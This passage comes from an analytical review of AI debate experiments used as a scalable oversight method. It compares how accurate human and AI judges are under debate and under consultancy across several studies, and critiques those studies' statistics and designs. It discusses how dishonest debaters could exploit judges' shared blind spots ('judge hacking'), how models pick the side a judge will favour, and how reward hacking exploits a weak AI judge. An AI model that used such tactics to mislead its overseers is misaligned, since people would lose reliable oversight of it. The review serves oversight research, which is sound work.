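However, this group started about 10 points lower than any of the other four. Guessing between two options gives 50% on average, so a group that starts at 41% should improve if some of its members simply guess again. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (*p* ≈ 0.18, uncorrected). But the debates did not move people at random, since 35% of those who started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who started out right. In consultancy, people who started out wrong and people who started out right changed their answers at similar rates (41%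 and 44%).

The title and abstract contrast a significant gain from debate with no significant gain from consultancy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two hardly differ. The proper test is a direct comparison of debate with consultancy, which Carro and colleagues don't report for their human judges, but it can be calculated from the published counts. After the session, 53 of 92 people in the debate group were right, compared with 39 of 80 in the consultancy group.

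Participants in the two experiments with a discussion stage also read a debate and answered the question again before talking to anyone, so their answers can be counted too. Including them raises the number of debate readers to 324, of whom 157 answered correctly before the debate and 190 afterwards. The calculations below are reconstructed from these counts and are not corrected for multiple tests.

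| Debate compared with consultancy | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy, main debate group | 8.9 | −6 to 24 | 0.25 |
| Change in accuracy, main debate group | 18.8 | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, all 324 debate readers | 9.9 | −2 to 22 | 0.11 |
| Change in accuracy, all 324 debate readers | 12.7 | −3 to 28 | 0.10 |

If only the main debate group is counted, the result depends on whether one compares final accuracy or the change in accuracy, because that group started so low. The two measures roughly agree when all the debate readers are included. Debate probably beat consultancy by about 10 to 13 points, but the experiment was too small to rule out no difference. Reliably detecting a 9-point difference in final accuracy would take about 500 people in each group.

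The evidence that reading a debate was better than reading nothing is much stronger. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, with 58 changes for the better and 25 for the worse. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The protocols also differed in ways other than the presence of an opponent. Judges questioned the consultant but only read the debates. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate experiment. In the consultancy group, 48 people believed the true general statement and 32 the false one, while the main debate group was almost evenly split. Carro and colleagues say they assigned participants to questions at random, but they don't say whether they also assigned them to protocols at random.

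In the main debate group, accuracy rose most among people who believed the false general statement, from 20.0% to 44.4%, though most of them still chose the wrong answer after the debate. Among those who believed the true statement, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own after correction, and people who believed the false statement had more room to improve.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. High confidence after a debate was some guide to accuracy, since judges who reported at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

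### Did the benefit carry over to related questions?

In one experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, after the debate about American policy in the 1970s, they might answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, they should pick the commercial flight.

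Before the debate, 50.6% of judges answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the related one correctly. The change could reflect a difference in difficulty between the questions, so Carro and colleagues tested the 58.4% against chance and found no significant difference (*p* = 1.0, or about 0.14 uncorrected). They nevertheless suggest that debate's benefit transfers to related questions, because final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's 57.6%.

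This doesn't follow, because the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points. If the true benefit of debate is about 10 points, that interval includes both complete transfer and no transfer. A better test would give the related questions to a third group that hadn't read any debate, and compare its accuracy on them with that of judges who had.

This is plausible, and the design gave it a good chance of happening because the debaters had to argue for the general statement throughout, but the data can't show whether it did.

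### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues got the highest accuracy in their study by combining judges' votes. They sorted 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had judged the same question but never met. The accuracy of simple majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant after correction (*p* = .028).

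A gain of nearly 20 points looks about twice as large as the gain for individuals, but much of this is arithmetic. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Among the 324 debate readers, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. The formula turns these into 47.7% and 62.8%, so a 10-point gain becomes a 15-point one without anyone judging any better. The simple vote achieved almost exactly 62.8%. Voting helps if judges are right more than half of the time and hurts if they are usually wrong. After the debates, weighting by confidence changed the result in favour of the truth in only two more groups out of 72, too few to show that it works better.

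Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy, but their confidence was higher afterward. In one experiment, two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with one of the researchers coordinating. Their accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person exchanged messages with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase well within chance variation, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

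### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI models as well. These are the results when the models received no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Correct before | Correct after | Corrected *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
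| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma became significantly worse. Consultancy, which the researchers tried only with Claude Sonnet 4, lowered that model's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = .041).

The study's title contrasts people, who corrected themselves, with weaker AI models, which didn't. Most of these models were still far more accurate than the human judges after the debates. They had probably learned many of the answers in training, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. The results show that debate can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, but they don't show that people are better judges.

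The three small models at the bottom of the table also favoured whichever argument came first. Without any instilled belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest argument came first and 42.4% when it came second, and Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time. Their average losses come mainly from the debates in which the honest argument came second, so order bias explains them better than persuasive dishonest arguments do.

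To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers then instructed AI judges to hold the true or the false general statement. Debate partly corrected some models with the false belief, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It made others more wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. But the researchers told the judges both to respond from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, some models may have been following the first instruction more closely than the second. The setup is therefore a poor model of how a person clings to a belief.

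### Minorities and majorities

The AI judges also deliberated in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, in which two copies received one general belief and the third received the opposite one. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

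Minority judges yielded to this pressure more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In the three-judge panels, those with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, which would challenge debate's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

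The evidence for that reading is weak. In the three-judge panels, judges with the true belief gave way more often, but the difference was not significant after correction (*p* = .22). The judges also weren't lying, since they were defending beliefs the researchers had given them, and those given the false belief may have held it more firmly. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave way 11.1% of the time and those with the false belief 27.8%. The effect of mixing was significant (*p* < .001), but the researchers can't tell from this design whether the variety of models or of personas caused it.

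### When judges share the same mistake

Systematic errors, which many judges make on the same claims, are more dangerous than random errors, which tend to cancel out over many verdicts. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. "Judge hacking" means exploiting the judge's biases to win. A recursive debate keeps narrowing to a smaller claim, like the OpenAI team's structured debates about physics.

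Recursion makes this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose judges are right about 95% of claims and all wrong about the same 5%, so adding more judges like them doesn't help. If the experimenters pick one claim at random, the judges will get it right 95% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can choose which of 20 claims to argue over, the probability that the judges are wrong about at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A debater who knows which claims the judges get wrong can steer the argument to one of them.

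Shared prior beliefs can cause such blind spots, as the human votes in Carro and colleagues' study show. After the debates, simple majority votes were right 83% of the time in groups where most members believed the true general statement. In groups where most believed the false one, they were right 42% of the time, up from 19% before the debates but still worse than chance. There were only 36 groups of each kind, but this is the pattern one would expect if voting magnifies shared errors.

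Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the danger, and the mixed AI panels offer some support for this. In panels of seven, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were copies of one model. The study did not test the idea with human juries, and the discussions among people brought no benefit.

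Both human experiments also assigned each debater a fixed answer to defend. Carro and colleagues concede that their results therefore concern average cases, not the worst claim a debater could steer towards. They also didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed. In their 2025 study, AI models received a description of a judge whose likely opinions conflicted with the models' own, and could choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favour. A debater with a similar description of a human judge could try to exploit that person's mistakes, and the 2026 accuracy figures don't measure how well people would resist.

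## Which differences in design could explain the different results

Six studies have measured how accurately people judge debates, and their designs differ in several ways at once. The last column of the table gives judges' accuracy with debate minus their accuracy in the comparison condition.

| Study | Debaters | Rounds | Judge could ask questions | Judge's access to the source | Comparison | Difference in points |
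| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-turn, 2022 | Freelance writers | 1 | No | Whole story, 90 seconds | Story and both sides' snippets | −2 to −3 |
| Two-turn, 2022 | Freelance writers | 2 | No | Whole story, up to 5 minutes per judgement | Story and both sides' snippets | about −2, not significant |
| Open-ended, 2023 | Students and researchers | No limit, average 2.7 | Yes | Quotations only | One human consultant | +10 |
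| Open-ended, 2023 | GPT-4 | No limit, average 3.8 | Yes | Quotations only | One GPT-4 consultant | −2, not significant |
| Story questions, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | In half of the conditions | Quotations only | One GPT-4-Turbo consultant | +10 |
| COVID-19 and climate claims, 2025 | GPT-4o | 3 | Yes | No hidden text | One GPT-4o consultant | +4 to +10 |
| Scientific developments, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | No | No hidden text | One Claude Opus 4.5 consultant | about +10, not significant |

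In both 2022 experiments, judges could read the story, but those experiments also had fewer rounds, no questions from the judge and a different comparison condition. Michael and colleagues give three reasons why debate may have worked better in 2023: the debates had no fixed end, judges could question the debaters, and the expertise gap was larger. They don't list the different comparison condition, which may matter as much as any of the three.

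### Debates without a fixed end

In the 2022 experiments, debaters faced at most one reply and never had to answer it. In 2023, the judge could always ask for another round. Michael and colleagues argue that this discouraged debaters from lying throughout the debate, because an opponent could expose a lie in the next round.

The extra length of the 2023 debates can't explain much by itself, since they averaged 2.7 rounds, only 0.7 more than the two-turn debates. They didn't show the judge more evidence either. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters, while the two writers in the single-turn experiment could attach six 250-character snippets between them, for up to 1,500 characters. The explanation must therefore be what debaters expected to happen next.

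If this explanation is right, debaters who know which speech is the last should lie more in it, and judges should do worse, even when the number of rounds is the same. None of the six studies tested this. The 2024 debates come closest, because they always ended after the third round and nobody could answer what a debater wrote in that round. Judges were still right 88% of the time, so debate can work with a fixed end.

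The 2024 debates are a weak test of the incentive to be honest, though. Students competing on a leaderboard learn over many debates that opponents will use careless lies against them. The 2024 debaters were models with no memory of earlier debates, and the software picked whichever draft of a speech looked most convincing, without considering how well it would hold up against a reply.

Several experiments with AI judges varied the number of rounds. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues ran debates of one to six rounds on 400 questions. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate. In consultancy, accuracy instead rose as the judge asked more questions.

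In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a second turn gave AI judges more to read but did not change their accuracy. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) similarly found that the gains levelled off after two rounds when models debated whether a document was relevant to a search.

A training experiment gives more support for longer debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model called Alice solves a mathematics problem, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. When Alice trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

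The researchers then added a critic, Bob, who earned a reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism offset this.

In training, a debater can learn from how the opponent's next speech changes its chances of winning, which is the kind of pressure Michael and colleagues describe. An extra round may therefore matter more in training than in a single debate between already trained models. But in early runs without a word limit on criticism, Bob's speeches grew longer until the judge sided with him on almost every problem.

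### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues think that questions made their debates more useful, because judges could clear up confusion and ask for specific evidence. If so, judges should be more accurate when they can ask questions. The pilots suggested this but produced no accuracy figures, and in 2024 judges were equally accurate with and without questions. In the 2026 study of scientific developments, people became more accurate after reading static debates, in which they couldn't ask questions. The lack of questions therefore can't by itself explain the 2022 results.

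Letting judges ask questions may even make debate look less useful, because questions also make consultancy a stronger baseline. The reconstructed figures from 2024 fit this explanation. Debate led consultancy by about 12 points in the static version and 7 in the interactive one, though the difference between those leads could easily be chance.

AI judges don't seem to benefit from questioning either. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters on the judge's behalf, every AI judge did slightly worse than with static debates.

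Judges' questions may still have helped in 2023 when the debaters were people. A question is only useful if the debater can answer it well, and participants in that experiment said it was hard to get new quotations from GPT-4 even by asking for them. Repeating the 2023 debates between people with a silent judge would test whether the questions helped.

### What the judge could find out alone

The judges in 2022 had access to the story that contained the answer, which was about 5,000 words long. Michael and colleagues suggest that these judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments, so they had little reason to pay attention to the debaters. Judges who couldn't see the story had to rely on the debate. If this is right, debate should improve on the unaided baseline by a lot when judges lack the information they need, but only by a little when they have it.

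The first broad test used AI judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates between copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine sets of questions, with the same model or weaker ones as judges. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

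When the article was hidden from them, judges were more accurate after a debate than without one, but no more accurate than judges who read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The 2022 and 2024 results are consistent with this pattern. In 2024, debate raised accuracy by 28 points among people who couldn't see the story. In 2022, people could skim the story, and the snippets and arguments together raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

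Debate can also help judges when no text is hidden from them. People judging claims about COVID-19 or little-known technologies became more accurate after such debates. Unlike the judges in 2022, they couldn't work out the answer from anything in front of them. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges may also have known many of the answers already. The results seem to depend on whether judges could answer reasonably well alone, and hiding a passage is one way to make sure they can't.

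In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at what the debaters must know. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. One copy of a model, the proposer, gave a solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, only the proposer spoke.

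Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a judge who approves every solution scores 70% if 70% of them are correct. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the judge's separate scores for correct and incorrect solutions. That judge would get 0.82 for the correct solutions and 0 for the incorrect ones, for an average of 0.41.

One experiment tested five pairs of models, and in every pair the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems. Debate helped in only three pairs, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the debater was also better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two it was not, so the judge had nothing to gain from the debater's verdict.

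The judges also behaved differently. In the three successful pairs, they nearly always checked the solution themselves. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one of the other pairs, the judge did so 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer, but 31% of the time when it also heard a critic. With a critic, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. A better critic and a more careful judge always occurred together, so the results from these five pairs can't show which matters more.

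In the 2022 experiments, the people who wrote the arguments had read the whole story, so they certainly knew more than the judges. It is less clear that the judges could use those arguments, even in the two-turn experiment, where the judges had more time.

Elasky and colleagues warn that their finding doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides. Their critic could choose whether to agree, so the judge could learn something from that choice. In an assigned debate, one side always defends each answer, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that they disagree.

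The same caution applies to their finding that removing all replies after the critic's first statement didn't measurably change the judge's performance. In the three successful pairs, at least 94% of the verdicts stayed the same. If the critic's verdict provides most of the benefit, later replies can add little. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge has to decide from the content of the speeches, so replies could matter more.

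### The studies asked different questions

The results may also differ because the experiments tested different things, an explanation Michael and colleagues don't offer. The 2022 experiments tested whether written arguments help a judge who already has evidence chosen by both sides. The 2023 experiment tested whether two opposing experts help a judge more than one expert who may be lying. Debate could help in the 2023 experiment but not in the 2022 ones without the results contradicting each other.

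In 2023, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with consultancy. Debate would have had this 10-point advantage even if judges had also scored 84% after seeing only the quotations from both sides. In that case, adding the arguments to the quotations would not have improved accuracy, the same result as in the 2022 experiments.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* provides evidence on part of this, because it used more than one kind of consultancy. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two consultants never see or answer each other's speeches. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses each of the two cases separately, and the researchers combine the verdicts. The AI judge's accuracy was as follows:

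| Protocol | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points on both groups of questions. On the easier questions, almost all of that advantage came from judges reading a case for each side, since double consultancy was only 0.3 points behind debate. On the harder questions, double consultancy was 3.7 points behind debate, so reading both cases accounted for 5.3 of the 9 points. The exchange between the debaters may therefore help with harder questions, but much of debate's advantage over single consultancy doesn't depend on it.

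Double consultancy includes arguments as well as quotations, so it can't show whether the arguments were necessary. The 2024 test with GPT-4-Turbo as judge separated the two, and accuracy was highest with quotations alone.

People who can't see the story may need more explanation than that judge did. In the 2023 debate about *The Cool War*, a quotation about "a fat little Russian" would have meant little to a judge who didn't know that it referred to Pashkov. In Carro and colleagues' debates about scientific developments, the judges saw no verified quotations, yet became more accurate. Arguments can evidently help people who have no better evidence, but they may add nothing for a judge who has the story and pointers to the relevant lines.

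Comparing debate with consultancy also favours debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Judges were just as likely to believe a consultant who had chosen wrongly as one who had chosen correctly. When an opponent was present, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a correct one.

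An opponent can help even when the expert isn't forced to lie. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer defend its own solution in their comparison condition, and debate still did better in three of their five pairs. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap with debate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from hearing from another model.

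A direct test of this explanation would hide the story from all the human judges and show them the same quotations from both sides, but show the arguments to only half of the judges. The test would need about 900 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%. That is nearly six times the number of human debates in 2023.

### The people who judged and debated

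The judges in the single-turn experiment were online workers paid by the question, which gave them a reason to hurry. A judge who was right 70% of the time earned 43 cents per question, made up of 15 cents in base pay and an average bonus of 28 cents. If another minute of checking raised the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, the judge would earn an average of 4 cents more, compared with 43 cents for moving on to the next question. The judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were paid by the hour, so reading carefully did not reduce their pay.

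The two-turn experiment makes it less likely that poor judging explains the 2022 results. Parrish and colleagues picked 16 experienced judges for their accuracy and gave them more time, yet the arguments still didn't help. In the 2026 study, people became more accurate even though each judged only one debate and hadn't practised on earlier ones. Careful, experienced judges probably get more out of a debate, but differences in experience don't explain why debate helped in one study and not the other.

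The debaters may matter more. The 2023 debates with GPT-4 had no fixed end, allowed questions and hid the story, the three features that Michael and colleagues credit. The judges came from the same group of participants. Yet debate did no better than consultancy, so those features don't guarantee an advantage over a single expert. The debaters must also find the right evidence and answer each other, and a single expert must be able to deceive people. GPT-4 did all of these poorly.

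It is harder to tell whether the 2022 writers were too weak. They had less practice at arguing than the 2023 students, but the researchers rated their arguments highly. The writers also had no opponent who could reply, so any weakness in their arguments may be due to the format rather than a lack of skill.

### How far AI judges can stand in for people

Most of the experiments that change one thing at a time use AI judges. Their results apply to people only if both respond to debates in similar ways. The 2024 experiment measured this on the same 47 questions:

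| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage of debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| AI judge | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

The human and AI judges both did better with debate, and neither gained from questions. But the advantage of debate was more than twice as large for the AI judge, mainly because a single consultant easily misled it. An experiment with AI judges can therefore correctly show that debate helps but greatly overstate how much it would help people.

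AI judges also had weaknesses that the human judges mostly lacked. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes trusted quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Swapping the order of the two answers could reverse a verdict, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. The human judges showed little preference for either answer's position when they had a transcript to read.

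Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that training may partly explain the different results. Developers mostly train and test language models on answering questions directly, so weighing two opposing cases may be unfamiliar to them, and they might judge debates worse than their general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues proposed training models to judge debates and running comparable studies with people.

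The models in these 2024 papers are now several generations old. Elasky and colleagues used much newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, but two of their five judges still did not benefit from a critic. They used no human judges, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have checked the critic's claims or merely summarised them.

The findings about the number of rounds are probably the least safe to apply to people. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate in long debates, apparently because it couldn't reason well about a growing transcript. People may lose track too, but probably not after two rounds of 150-word speeches. None of the 16 human judges who answered the 2024 survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, whereas the AI judges often learned nothing more after that round.
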